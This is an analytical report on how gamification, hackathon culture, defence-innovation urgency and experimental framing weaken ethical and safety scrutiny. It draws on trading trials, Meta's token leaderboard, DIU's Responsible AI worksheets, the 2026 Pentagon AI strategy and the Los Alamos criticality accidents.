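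Software engineers differ greatly from people earning a dollar or two in a short simulation. An engineer knows her field, and her colleagues will see her position on a leaderboard. If it affects her promotion, she has a much stronger reason to try to raise her score than someone playing for eight cents, though she also has more to lose from a visible disaster. The trials were also too short to show whether people get bored with points or, as Nguyen would fear, gradually come to care about little else. In the UK trial, most of the features raised the riskiness of final portfolios more among people under 35 than among older people. That might matter in a young industry, but subgroup findings like this often fail to replicate.

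### Doing the right thing for a badge

A company could instead give points for security reviews. Tae Wan Kim, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that gamified actions can "remain right in outcome but become defective in moral quality", as Miller reports for the university in *Study Finds That Workplace Gamification Erodes Employee Moral Agency*. Kim's 2026 paper is about the worker's own motives, whereas earlier ethical work, including Kim and Werbach's *More Than Just a Game*, dealt with companies that use gamification to exploit or manipulate people.

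An engineer who reviews a colleague's agent to get a badge may find the same bug as one who does it to protect customers, but she isn't acting for the customers' sake. Kim thinks that if a scoring system makes this her usual motive, her work has lost moral worth, even if she gets better at it. He also fears that when a profession justifies itself by metrics, its members will lose their shared understanding of what the work is for.

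Kim's starkest example is drone warfare. Former US Air Force drone operators have described a "PlayStation mentality" and compared missions to playing a video game. In Kim's account, leaderboards and badges shift operators' attention from the lives at stake to the excitement of "leveling up". But the example doesn't isolate the effect of scores. Operators often watch their targets on a screen from another continent, which could make killing feel unreal even without scores. Operators may also call missions games as their own form of moral disengagement.

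Kim's other example is much milder. Omnicare, a pharmaceutical services company, gamified its help desk with a system named OmniQuest, and one employee said they couldn't wait to see their badges each night. If callers got good help, it's hard to see who was worse off, and many people would say he is asking too much of someone on a night shift.

A similar reply applies to engineers. Customers want an engineer to check the agent and probably don't mind why she does it. But her motives affect what she does when her work isn't scored. If she reviews programs only for points, she has no reason to mention a hazard that the review form leaves out, and every form leaves something out. Kim's moral complaint therefore also implies a safety problem. Researchers could test this prediction by planting hazards outside the scored part of a task, but neither of his examples does that.

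Some critics of gamification would respond that badges are a poor imitation of play, and that staff would flourish if they could play for its own sake. Butler and Spoelstra call this belief a faith, in an almost literal sense. They trace it to Aristotle, who held that the best activities are worth doing for themselves, and to the Catholic theologians Hugo Rahner and Romano Guardini, who thought that play brought people closer to God. Aristotle himself ranked play lower, as rest that prepares people for more work.

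Butler and Spoelstra give serious slot-machine gamblers as a counterexample. These gamblers play more to stay absorbed than to win, and money stops feeling real to them while they play. If engineers can become absorbed in the same way, replacing the points with something more enjoyable would not make a hack week safer.

The UK trial only slightly supports this argument. People who saw any of the four features copied out fewer codes, and so gave up money they could easily have earned. But this was also true of people who only saw prices flash red and green, so distraction explains the result at least as well as play does.

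Nguyen is more hopeful about games. In his 2026 book *The Score*, he asks why scoring systems feel liberating in games but deadening in institutions. One difference is that a board game ends, and the players can go back to caring about other things. A hack-week prize has the same advantage over the leaderboard on the screen by the lifts, because the contest ends with the week.

### Scoring care and adding friction

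The 2026 Ontario trial is the best evidence that a score can reward care as well as haste. A company could give points for reporting hazards or for writing tests that break its own programs. Prize competitions for finding flaws already work this way.

But diversification was easy to score. A computer can calculate exactly how evenly someone has spread their money, so the only way to raise the score was to do what the regulator wanted. Nobody can calculate the quality of a security review that way. If a company counts reviews, two engineers can approve each other's work in thirty seconds and both climb the leaderboard. If it counts reported hazards, they can report trivial ones. It would do better to count something software can verify, such as how many agents still have an employee's password a week after the event.

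A company can also keep the scoring as it is and slow risky actions with small obstacles, which designers call friction. A typical example is a screen where an investor must confirm a high-risk trade. In its 2022 report, the Ontario Securities Commission cited an online experiment in which people became less willing to share false headlines after they had to explain how they knew whether a headline was true. The Commission also thought friction might offset some of the effect of game features, but only for theoretical reasons.

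The regulator's 2026 report was more encouraging about friction. However, the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais explains in *OSC's Latest Report On Gamification* (2026) that this finding came from a review of existing literature and practice, and that the regulator recommended more research. None of the trials described here tested whether combining points with a confirmation step would eliminate the extra trades.

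Friction probably works better when it demands more thought. People soon learn to click "yes" without reading, but getting approval from a second engineer at least requires a conversation. The invented company already had that rule, and its engineer got around it by typing in her own password.

### Claudeonomics

In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that employees at Meta, which develops its own AI models, were competing to use the most AI. One employee had built an internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude, that ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes.

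The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* describes a leaderboard covering more than 85,000 employees, who used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user consumed 281 billion. Employees could win titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", and some left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals.

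People call this habit tokenmaxxing, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* brought it to a wide audience of software engineers. It illustrates Goodhart's law, since token use gives some indication of how much people work with AI until they start using tokens just to raise the total. Another newsletter, Engineering Leadership, asked whether staff were becoming more productive or only better at looking productive. The result is also what we would expect from the Ontario points trial, because anyone can climb a ranking of token use just by using more tokens.

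Wasting tokens isn't necessarily dangerous. An agent that summarises the same documents all night harms nobody, but one with access to live systems could do damage while its owner is asleep. Some reports have linked tokenmaxxing to outages, but staff who are new to AI tools or in a hurry could cause outages without any leaderboard. The reports are therefore weak evidence unless somebody traces a particular outage to work an employee did for the ranking.

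Claudeonomics disappeared two days after the news broke. According to Fortune (2026), a notice on the page described it as "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and said it was closing because someone had shared its data outside the company. The notice did not mention waste or risk. Meta said that the employee had taken the leaderboard down by choice, without a request from the company.

The episode is closer to AI development than any of the trading trials, but it is much weaker evidence about cause and effect. Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, had told staff the previous year that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. Someone who left an agent running overnight may have wanted a leaderboard title, or may have worried that low AI use would look bad at their next review. Separating these motives would require a similar group of employees who faced the same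 expectation but had no leaderboard. Meta also had an official dashboard that tracked its software engineers' token use, so they had reason to care about their totals even without the leaderboard's titles.

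## What happens to ethical scrutiny in a hackathon?

People at hackathons notice ethical problems, mostly early on, but tend to set them aside once the team has to get something working. The deadline seems to explain this better than a sense that the work is only a game. Teams abandon most projects within days, which limits the harm, so the remaining risk depends largely on what happens to the few projects that continue.

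### Twenty-four hours and a demo

The first hackathons were partly repair sessions. Programmers who normally worked together online met in person for a few days to fix bugs and maintain their shared software, as Irani (2015) explains in *Hackathons and the Making of Entrepreneurial Citizenship*. So a short, intense event doesn't have to neglect safety, and could even be devoted to it.

Companies, universities and governments later adopted the hackathon format to generate new ideas, and the usual product became a demo, a prototype that works well enough to show an audience. For *University Hackathons*, Clary (2020) observed three hackathons at a public university in the southeastern United States. Each had an opening ceremony, about 24 hours of building, an exhibition and a closing ceremony where the organisers announced the winners.

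According to Falk, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice*, organisers often encourage people to be bold and work outside their own field, and nobody minds much if a team finishes with nothing. This is a good way to learn, but it means that participants may not know how the kind of thing they are building usually goes wrong. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, found that the average participant's profile listed skills in about a quarter of the technologies their project needed.

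A software team normally faces questions when it asks for access to a live system and again when it wants to release the product. In a hackathon, the team asks for access within hours, when there is hardly a design to review, and it never faces a release review because a demo isn't a release. A security team that takes two days to answer a request can't approve anything during a 24-hour event. A demo also only has to work once, with inputs the presenter has chosen. The hack-week engineer's Friday demo would succeed even if her agent sometimes refunded the wrong customers, as long as it refunded the right one during the demo.

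Judges could look for such faults. They usually score projects on criteria that the organisers publish in advance, and the organisers could easily include safety. But organisers typically want innovative ideas, and teams rarely expect to deal with the consequences of what they build. In surveys reported in *One-off Events?* (Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues, 2022), hackathon participants were satisfied with their projects but had little intention of working on them further.

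### The anthropologist who walked out

Irani took part in a five-day hackathon on open government during fourteen months of fieldwork in Delhi's design studios. Vipin, a senior partner at the studio that organised it, chose the participants from thirty applicants. All of them had trained as engineers except Prem, a legal anthropologist who had studied how land law works in villages.

Vipin wanted a website where citizens could point out loopholes in draft laws. Prem objected that better drafting wouldn't change much, because powerful people in the villages could do more or less as they liked regardless of the law. He also noted that only about one Indian in ten used the internet at the time. He was asking who the project would serve and whether it was worth building, which are questions ethical scrutiny is supposed to raise.

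The group listened, up to a point, and redesigned the site around activist groups that could carry poorer people's demands to their politicians. But the programmers kept asking for time limits on the debate, and reaching villagers by phone or radio would have taken far longer than five days. One programmer, Krish, accepted this as the long-term aim but said that for now they would "chop off everything" that didn't fit.

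Prem left after a strained argument with Vipin. He had a family to look after and grant applications to write, and he didn't trust Vipin to follow through on the group's plans. Vipin told Irani that he routinely picked people who would be comfortable together, because there was no time for conflict. An organiser who picks people this way keeps out the people most likely to object.

The others kept Prem's version of the idea. On the morning of the launch, the software had broken links and a database that did very little, so they showed slides. Two years later the demo was still on Irani's laptop.

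Irani argues that hackathons always shape the people who take part, though they only sometimes produce technology. They teach what the studio called a "bias to action", a preference for making things over debating them. If she is right, even a hackathon whose projects all fail could weaken scrutiny in ordinary work. Her evidence that hackathons change participants is weaker than her account of the event. The studio's job advertisements already asked for a bias for action, so it may have attracted people who thought that way before they joined. She also did not compare how participants worked before and after the five days.

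### Sponsors, toys and absent people

The sociologists Sharon Zukin and Max Papadantonakis spent a year observing seven sponsored public hackathons in New York, mainly to study unpaid labour. As Ferreira (2018) reports in *Are hackathons just cons?*, an article for the online magazine Makery, they concluded that participants gain skills and contacts but sponsors have most of the power. Their findings bear on ethics only indirectly, through how participants spend their time. One computer scientist told Ferreira that at bad events half the coding time goes on getting the sponsor's software to work or reading its specifications. That leaves less time to think about who might use the result.

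The hackers Ferreira interviewed all said hackathons were fun, and Zukin agreed that most participants don't feel exploited. Enjoyment may help a sponsor get unpaid work, but it doesn't make that work careless.

*Staging the hackathon* makes a more direct case against playfulness. At an event in Leeds, a speaker said the day should be "fun, creative and informal", and toys, Lego and crayons covered the tables. The article argues that talk of play and creativity routinely defuses political questions at hackathons, perhaps because a playful setting makes them awkward to raise. In Delhi, though, a production schedule was enough to cut the debate short.

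The people a project is supposed to help are often missing too. In *Hack for impact*, Faludi (2023) describes coaching teams at six hackathons with social aims in Hungary, Austria and Serbia. At the three educational ones, nobody the projects were meant to help took part. Teams looked up statistics about these people and put a lot of effort into estimating how many users their projects would get.

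At one hackathon, someone rewrote Faludi's feedback survey with sexist comments and a remark that vulnerable groups "are responsible for their own vulnerability". Blaming the victim is one of Bandura's forms of moral disengagement, and here it looks like part of a joke. But Faludi allows for several interpretations, and one vandalised survey can't show what the other participants thought.

### A hackathon about ethics

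An obvious remedy is to make ethics part of the contest. Patel, Webb and colleagues describe one attempt, by a team mostly from the University of Oxford, in *Harnessing Interdisciplinarity to Promote the Ethical Design of AI Systems*. Over a weekend in the summer of 2018, thirty people built tools to give users more power over AI-driven online services. All but one of the participants were students, in subjects ranging from computer science to law and film directing.

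Participants began with talks on digital ethics, addictive design and European data-protection law. They then formed teams and worked for five to eight hours on the first day and up to four on the second, with nine mentors available over the weekend. Two of the five judging criteria were whether the project addressed an important ethical problem and whether its solution rested on ethical principles. The other three were commercial viability, design and how close the tool was to a working product. First prize went to a tool that would help large companies check their past hiring for discrimination.

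Participants discussed ethics most while they were choosing what to build. After that, technical work usually took priority, even when mentors told teams to think about ethics again. The programmers often built the tool on their own while their teammates did minor jobs such as designing logos.

One social science student doubted whether the team had the right to use certain Twitter data but kept quiet, reasoning that if the worry was correct, "then we cannot do that project". The student saw the problem, but raising it would have put the whole weekend's work at risk. The organisers had left teams to find their own data, with help if they needed it. Providing data already cleared for use might have helped this student more than another talk on ethics.

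The event did have some benefits. Of the five people who rated their confidence in building ethics into their work both before and after, four felt more confident at the end. But feeling more confident doesn't mean they became more skilled, and only eight of the thirty filled in the closing questionnaire. A better sign is a computer science student's remark that programmers alone would have written more code but "completely neglected" the question of what problem they were trying to solve.

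Patel and colleagues regard the event as a success, but they recommend practising on short case studies first and asking for lighter products, such as mock-ups, so that people who can't code have more to do. They would also drop the word "hackathon", which they think gave experienced hackers too much authority.

They had no ordinary hackathon or working week to compare it with. Ordinary work may not involve much more ethical scrutiny, in which case a hackathon would have little to remove. They cite an earlier study of British computing researchers, many of whom at first resisted questions about the social consequences of their work. Some eventually admitted that nobody had ever asked them such questions.

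### What is still running on Monday

Most hackathon software is never developed far enough to harm anyone. The New Inquiry's *The Trouble With White Hats* describes the results of civic hackathons as fragments, with code repositories that are often empty except perhaps for a file stating good intentions.

Nolte and colleagues measured how long teams kept working on their projects after a hackathon. They started with 592 projects from 73 hackathons held in spring 2018, excluded those with incomplete records or from very small or online events, and tracked changes to the code. More than half of the teams had said they planned to continue, but only about 35% of projects had at least one change after the event. The share had fallen to 17% by the sixth day and to under 4% after five months.

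Teams that won one of a few prizes at a large event were more likely to keep working on their projects in the first few days afterwards. Continuing for longer was associated with a team's range of skills, how well those skills fitted the project, and plans to reach more users. It is partly reassuring that better-qualified teams last longer, but the teams that last are also more likely to want other people to use what they have built.

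Counting code changes can also miss software that people still use. If nobody changes the billing agent's code after Friday, this method would class it as abandoned, even though it's still running.

Code can also outlive its project when other projects reuse it. Mahmoud and colleagues traced the files in 22,183 hackathon projects through a huge archive of open-source software. Only about 9% of the code files were written during the event, since teams rely heavily on existing packages. Roughly a third of those new files later appeared unaltered in other projects, mostly small ones, usually without the knowledge of the people who wrote them.

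Some of these files are boilerplate that anyone might copy, so the figure probably overstates how far hackathon ideas spread. But it leaves out code that people altered slightly before reusing. Most people who reused the code found it easy to use, but such code can still have a security hole, and an author who discovers one later can't warn people she doesn't know about.

Both studies rely on Devpost, a public database of mostly student hackathons. Projects probably survive more often inside companies, where the prototype may already be connected to something people use. Nolte and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it on corporate hackathons, in which projects were more likely to continue if they extended an existing product, as the billing agent does.

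### The event or the missing step after it

Some organisers promise a check after the event. At a French government hackathon under President Hollande, Mounir Mahjoubi, who later became secretary of state for digital affairs, said that professionals would validate any successful project a second time before the public could use it. Ferreira writes that, to Makery's knowledge, no project went through this process. Perhaps none got far enough to need the check. A French law firm had the winning students develop their tool during an internship, which gave the firm time to review it, though Ferreira doesn't say whether anyone did.

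Meta, which now develops AI, regularly held hackathons when it was still called Facebook. It used them to explore new projects and, according to Irani, to teach employees to "move fast and break things". A company's account of a product that began at a hackathon can be accurate, but it is useful evidence about ethical scrutiny only if it explains who reviewed the prototype before release and whether that person could have stopped the release.

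Skipping review after a hackathon is usually a bigger safety hazard than skipping it during the event. A prototype that nobody uses can't do much damage, and a review before release can still find a stray password or a security hole. The exception is when participants can reach live systems or real personal data during the event, because harm may then occur before any review. The hack-week engineer had this kind of access from Wednesday night.

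Ethical scrutiny is harder to restore after the hackathon. A team can most easily drop an idea in the first few hours, which is also when the Oxford teams talked about ethics most. By the time a reviewer sees a prize-winning demo, the team has working software that an audience has applauded, and anyone like Prem may have gone home. A longer opening phase might help, since Faludi found that teams that spent longer defining the problem were more likely to come up with something socially useful.

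## Have defence innovation units kept restraint while moving fast?

Some defence innovation units have tried to show restraint while moving fast. In 2021 the best-known American unit began asking its contractors who their AI systems could harm, but there is little evidence that the answers changed any decisions. In 2026 its parent department told staff that moving too slowly was the greater danger. Military leaders justify haste mainly by citing war and foreign rivals, so these units provide better evidence about the effects of urgency and of labelling work experimental than about the effects of play.

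### Buying before the technology is out of date

Ordinary military purchasing suits warships, which take years to build and stay in service for decades, but software bought the same way can be obsolete before it arrives. *'Prototype warfare'* (Hoijtink, 2022) describes a common belief in Western armed forces that slow purchasing is helping China and Russia catch up.

In 2015 the US defense secretary, Ash Carter, launched an office to bring in technology from start-ups, as Schwarz recounts in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025). The office was originally called Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, but it later dropped "Experimental" and is now the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU).

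Jared Dunnmon, then technical director for AI at the US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), told Federal News Network that DIU starts by finding a military office with a need. It publishes a short description and invites bids, including from companies that don't usually work for the military. It signs a contract within months, and the company then has a year or two to make a prototype work. If the prototype meets the office's criteria, the contract lets DIU spread it more widely through the military. These contracts, known as Other Transactions, avoid many of the rules that govern ordinary purchases.

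Many purchasing rules exist to keep competition fair or account for public money, so shortening the process doesn't necessarily make it less careful. Prototypes can also be the cautious choice. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, draws on Stephen Rosen's account of how armed forces can test prototypes in exercises and delay the decision to mass-produce them. *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes a similar approach for the Royal Navy, which would expand only selected prototypes.

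The units also borrowed habits from start-ups. Hoijtink quotes advocates in the British Army who wanted units to "fail early and fail small" and soldiers to have a "higher than normal tolerance for failure". According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project that collaborates with Hoijtink, such units often start work without formal approval, much as the hack-week engineer did. In 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said at a venture capital firm's event that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", but she made an exception for the law and the Constitution.

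### Hackathons with a military customer

City AM's *Hackathons help UK defence tech take flight* describes a 24-hour hackathon at Sandhurst, the British Army's officer training academy. Teams worked on flying drones without GPS, making cheap battlefield sensors and evacuating casualties with autonomous systems. The organiser, Benjamin Wolba, advised contestants to turn their prototype into a product and then build a company to get it to the front line.

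Forces News' *London Defence Tech Hackathon tackles Ukraine’s frontline conundrum* describes a two-day event in London where teams worked on problems taken directly from Ukraine. Ukrainian drone and electronic warfare operators commented on the teams' ideas in a two-hour video call, and venture capitalists attended. The winners designed a system that tracks drones by the signals they emit.

Britain's Ministry of Defence also runs hackathons for its own staff, often on gentler subjects. Defence Digital's *Three...Two...One...Get Hacking!* (2024) describes the 2023 event, which the ministry hosted with Microsoft and Amazon and where one team made an app to tell new recruits about life in defence. The RAF's *The Defence Hackathon* (2025) describes a 48-hour event with four set problems, including scouting helicopter landing zones and coordinating disaster aid. Ten teams pitched to senior defence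 leaders, and a Ministry of Defence software team took on the winning project.

AI companies have joined in too. OpenAI and Meta were among the sponsors of Critical Ops, a three-day hackathon that students from three universities held in Washington in 2026. Chen, one of the organisers, describes it in *How to Win a Defense Tech Hackathon*. The problems came from real defence and intelligence work, and the judges included the US Navy's chief technology officer. First prize went to a project that used drone swarms to build 3D models for planning missions. OpenAI and Meta each had a prize track, and the winner of Meta's track was a system to help combat medics deal with mass casualties.

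None of these accounts mentions a legal or ethical review. They are news stories, publicity and advice to contestants, so they might have left out a review that took place. But Chen's list of teams' mistakes gives some idea of what mentors were looking for. Teams built too many features, were vague about their users and asked for help too late.

The organisers could reasonably reply that a review should come later. Dignitas Ukraine's *Inside Ukraine's Defense-Tech Hackathons* describes a team in Paris that built an automatic turret to defend against small drones. A treaty obliges France, like Britain, to check whether new weapons are lawful, and French lawyers could examine the turret before the army bought one.

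At military hackathons, as at others, the question of whether to build something at all is harder to postpone, and the military has already mostly decided it. Chen noticed that successful teams took the problem statements exactly as written. That is fine if the people who wrote the statements considered who might get hurt, but it gives contestants little reason to consider that themselves.

### An experiment on the Dutch public

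Robert Leonhard, an American lieutenant colonel, coined the term "prototype warfare" in 1998. He thought technology would soon change too fast for mass production, so armies should fight with small batches of new weapons made for particular missions. Today's advocates also want troops to try out prototypes in real operations and report what they learn.

Hoijtink objects that if every failure is a lesson, no failure can count against the project. An experiment that goes badly only shows the need for a better one. The people who suffer from the failures are usually elsewhere, in the country where the military is experimenting.

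Her main example is domestic. In 2019 Dutch army intelligence formed a unit to practise analysing online information, but it soon ran into privacy law because the army, unlike the military intelligence service, had no legal basis for collecting such data. In March 2020, days after the first COVID lockdown began, the army opened a Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, staffed almost entirely by people from the earlier unit, and offered its services to the national COVID task force. On the first day, the officer in charge told staff, "Prepare for experiments. We are reinventing ourselves."

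Some of the centre's work was useful, such as predicting shortages of hospital supplies. But it also monitored anti-vaccination groups and the Dutch Black Lives Matter movement, and sent its analyses to the national police and others. It still had no legal basis for this. After the newspaper NRC Handelsblad exposed the centre in November 2020, the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told parliament that it was merely "experimental in character". Hoijtink takes this to imply that a legal basis was irrelevant. Bijleveld, who had not known the full scope of the work, also suspended the work and ordered an independent investigation.

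Here an experimental label did substitute for legal permission. The army had wanted to collect the data before the pandemic, so the label didn't create that desire. The emergency gave the army its opportunity, and the minister used the label as a defence when people objected. However, the outcome fits poorly with Hoijtink's claim that experimental warfare is largely insulated from criticism, because journalists and members of parliament got the work stopped, at least for a time.

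### Investors and soldiers in a hurry

Schwarz thinks the haste comes from venture capital. Funds usually have ten to twelve years to sell their stakes, and about 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns. Every start-up in a fund therefore has to aim for enormous growth, even though most will fail, and this rewards founders for overpromising and tolerating mistakes. Investors also need customers who will buy quickly, and Schwarz argues that they use lobbying, legislation and myth-making to turn armed forces into such customers. One success can make up for an investor's losses on many failed companies, but weapons that work don't make up for the harm to people hit by mistake by a faulty one.

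If she's right, getting rid of hackathons and jokey names would make little difference. But a start-up's incentive to overpromise doesn't show that military testers believed its promises. A better way to find out would be to compare how often products from venture-backed firms and from traditional arms manufacturers fail after passing military tests.

Soldiers can die because a jammer arrives late as well as because it doesn't work, and Ukraine is the usual example of the danger of delay. Dignitas Ukraine, a charity that supplies drones and trains soldiers, says Germany takes five to seven years to turn an idea into equipment in use, while Ukraine takes months. It adds that what worked two years ago may already be outdated. German officers at a hackathon in Berlin said that without Ukrainian training their chances of surviving real combat would be very low. The charity is hardly neutral,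 and these comparisons don't show how many lives faster purchasing saves.

In Ukraine, users also closely supervise fast development. At a hackathon in Kyiv, soldiers from the 3rd Assault Brigade told teams bluntly which ideas would fail in combat. Their feedback is a good test of whether a device works but a weaker test of whether it will harm the wrong people, because civilians near the target aren't consulted on the design. Still, Hoijtink's worry about experiments on people far away applies less to a country defending its own towns than to Western forces abroad.

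### Three worksheets

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including that systems should be traceable and governable. Companies wanted to know what this meant for their projects, so DIU and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the Responsible AI Guidelines, which DIU published in November 2021. The guidelines are mainly worksheets of questions, one for each of three phases.

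*Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (Dunnmon and VentureBeat, 2021) describes planning as the first phase. The team defines the task, decides how to measure success and picks a benchmark to compare the system with. It checks where the data come from and whether they are relevant, and identifies the users and anyone else with a stake in the system. It also does harms modelling, working out who the system might hurt and how. The hack-week engineer could have answered most of these questions in a few minutes, but harms modelling would have made her think about customers whom her agent might wrongly refuse a refund.

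During development, the team writes the code and evaluates it repeatedly. It must also deal with the effects of flawed data and plan for audits. In deployment, the team must confirm that new data haven't made the system worse, reassess harms and keep checking quality. Dunnmon stressed that this work never ends, because changes in the world can make a model's assumptions false.

Perez reported for the news site MeriTalk that DIU tried the guidelines on projects in predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis. *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*, from Quantifind, a company that took part, describes two case studies, one on a healthcare project involving Google and one on countering foreign influence campaigns. These projects could harm people, but none was an obvious test of whether DIU would turn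 down a promising weapon. VentureBeat noted that DIU said nothing about autonomous weapons.

The best evidence that the questions changed anyone's mind comes from Dunnmon, who said that some people saw how much work it would take to maintain an AI system and weren't sure it was worth it. DIU told them that this might be the right answer. He didn't name the projects or say whether anyone cancelled them, and the objection was about workload rather than ethics. In Emerj's *The DIU’s Responsible AI Guidelines*, Dunnmon and Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon wrote that the work had sped up programmes and "helped avoid potential bad outcomes", but they gave no example.

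The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* is more candid. Eleven companies tried the guidelines that year. DIU estimated that the three worksheets should take roughly 6 to 18 hours in total, which isn't much for a project lasting a year or more. Even so, some companies' first answers were too short for DIU to judge whether they had complied. DIU also told its partners that completing the process successfully meant raising and recording problems, even unsolved ones.

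The deployment phase was the weakest. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring a model in use, and many had to rely on the company to monitor itself. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defence establishment had ever audited an AI system after deployment. DIU's willingness to admit this suggests that it took the exercise seriously, but the gaps also suggest that systems received less scrutiny once they began to affect people.

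### Speed against "imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which here could mean getting an AI system to do what people intend, as it does in AI research, or getting every office in a large organisation to agree.

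Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. He also applied the same judgement to projects with very different dangers. One gives general-purpose AI models to the department's three million staff. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In 2022 DIU had recommended a quick risk assessment to sort projects by how much scrutiny they needed, which would let the department hurry the first kind of project and slow down the second.

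The strategy also calls for eliminating "blockers", and the same sentence lists testing and certification alongside contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw testing rules as obstacles themselves, though he may have meant only obstacles that hold up testing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. DIU's guidelines aren't in a statute, so the board could presumably waive them too.

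Some of the methods resemble a leaderboard. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must "track and rank" a wide group of AI projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. Future funding will depend largely on measures of how much people use each system and what it does for the mission. Hegseth ordered no measure of errors or accidents. If people in the department respond to scores as the volunteers in the trading experiments did, they will deploy more systems without testing them more carefully.

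The strategy also redefines "Responsible AI". Under that heading, Hegseth called for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. Lawfulness is an important limit, but a narrower test than asking who a system could harm and whether anyone should build it.

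He didn't mention DIU's worksheets, though he told the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy. It's unclear whether DIU still uses them. The department's wider Responsible AI programme survived, at least formally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined it in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists 378 reported uses of AI across the department and finds that the CDAO had problems with staffing and coordination. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledged AI projects, some of them weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The new strategy may have made this worse, but a shortage of trained staff alone could produce the same result.

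Outsiders may now find it harder to tell whether defence innovation units have kept restraint. In November 2026, Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the US Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, had been renamed the SIO, and that experts were urging it to publish more, as the CDAO had done.

The stakes have risen since Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot to find objects in surveillance video. The general in charge saw it as the start of prototype warfare. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command has since used Anthropic's Claude in a military operation, Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

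### War as a reason to hurry

Very little of this involves a play frame, because participants know their actions have consequences. Conor Walker, a former member of the Parachute Regiment who competed in London, said of his team's work on intercepting drones, "This is actually going to affect people."

Playful touches appear in efforts to promote both speed and caution. Hegseth's strategy includes a simulation project named Ender's Foundry, presumably after *Ender's Game*, a 1985 novel in which a boy destroys an alien civilisation while believing he is in a training exercise. DIU's training materials for its ethics guidelines include a light-hearted exercise about drones that deliver pizza.

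Urgency weakens checking by making delay seem more dangerous, whereas a play frame would make a targeting program seem less dangerous than it is. Hegseth told staff to approach risk "as if we were at war". An officer following that instruction might expect the program to make serious mistakes and still approve it because she thinks waiting would be worse. Ukraine's experience suggests that she would sometimes be right, but she can only know that if someone has tested the program.

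DIU's history offers a rough comparison. The unit was already building prototypes quickly under flexible contracts when it wrote its guidelines, so working like a start-up didn't stop it from asking ethical questions. The clearest change by 2026 was in what the department's leaders demanded. Much else had changed too, including the government and what AI models could do, and the earlier scrutiny was fairly thin. But pressure from above fits the timing better than a playful culture does.

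AI companies also build prototypes quickly and worry about rivals, so talk of a race could affect their engineers in the same way. These companies have a weaker excuse for hurrying than defence units, because a competitor's better model doesn't usually put anyone's life at immediate risk. But an engineer who hears every day that her company must win may still come to see time spent testing as an advantage for its rivals.

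## Did a playful or experimental attitude contribute to past accidents?

Bravado probably contributed to one of two deaths at Los Alamos in the 1940s and to the loss of the Titan submersible in 2023, although neither is a clear case of play. In the accident closest to AI development, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The official findings concern weak supervision and missing safeguards, with no sign of playfulness. These three disasters can't show whether playful teams have more accidents than serious ones, because playful teams that avoid accidents are rarely studied in the same detail.

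### Tickling the dragon's tail

To build an atomic bomb, the physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico had to find out how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms, but most of the neutrons escape if the piece of metal is small. Surrounding the metal with a material that reflects neutrons keeps more of them inside.

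*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) explains how the physicists approached the danger point. They added material in small steps and counted neutrons after each one. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, the assembly multiplies the neutrons from a starting source by 1/(1 − k), which is 20 when k is 0.95 and 100 when k is 0.99. Above 1, the reaction grows by itself. By plotting the measurements, the physicists could predict where this would happen and stop short of it, but someone stacking the pieces by hand could still drop one.

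On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was surrounding a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere with tungsten carbide bricks when one slipped from his hand and fell onto the assembly. He quickly pushed it off, but had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died within a month.

Nine months later, Louis Slotin was demonstrating an experiment with the same sphere. He had placed it between two beryllium half-shells, with only a screwdriver holding up one edge of the top half. The top half slipped and closed the gap. Slotin pulled it off at once, but he died nine days later.

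Physicists called this sort of work "tickling the dragon's tail", the nickname in the title of Today I Found Out's *The Heart of a Nuclear Bomb and “Tickling the Dragon’s Tail”*. Slotin also had a reputation for taking chances. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) describes how he once decided on his own to swim in a reactor pool to repair equipment so that experiments could go ahead on Monday. It calls his attitude to experimental safety "lax" and links it to his death.

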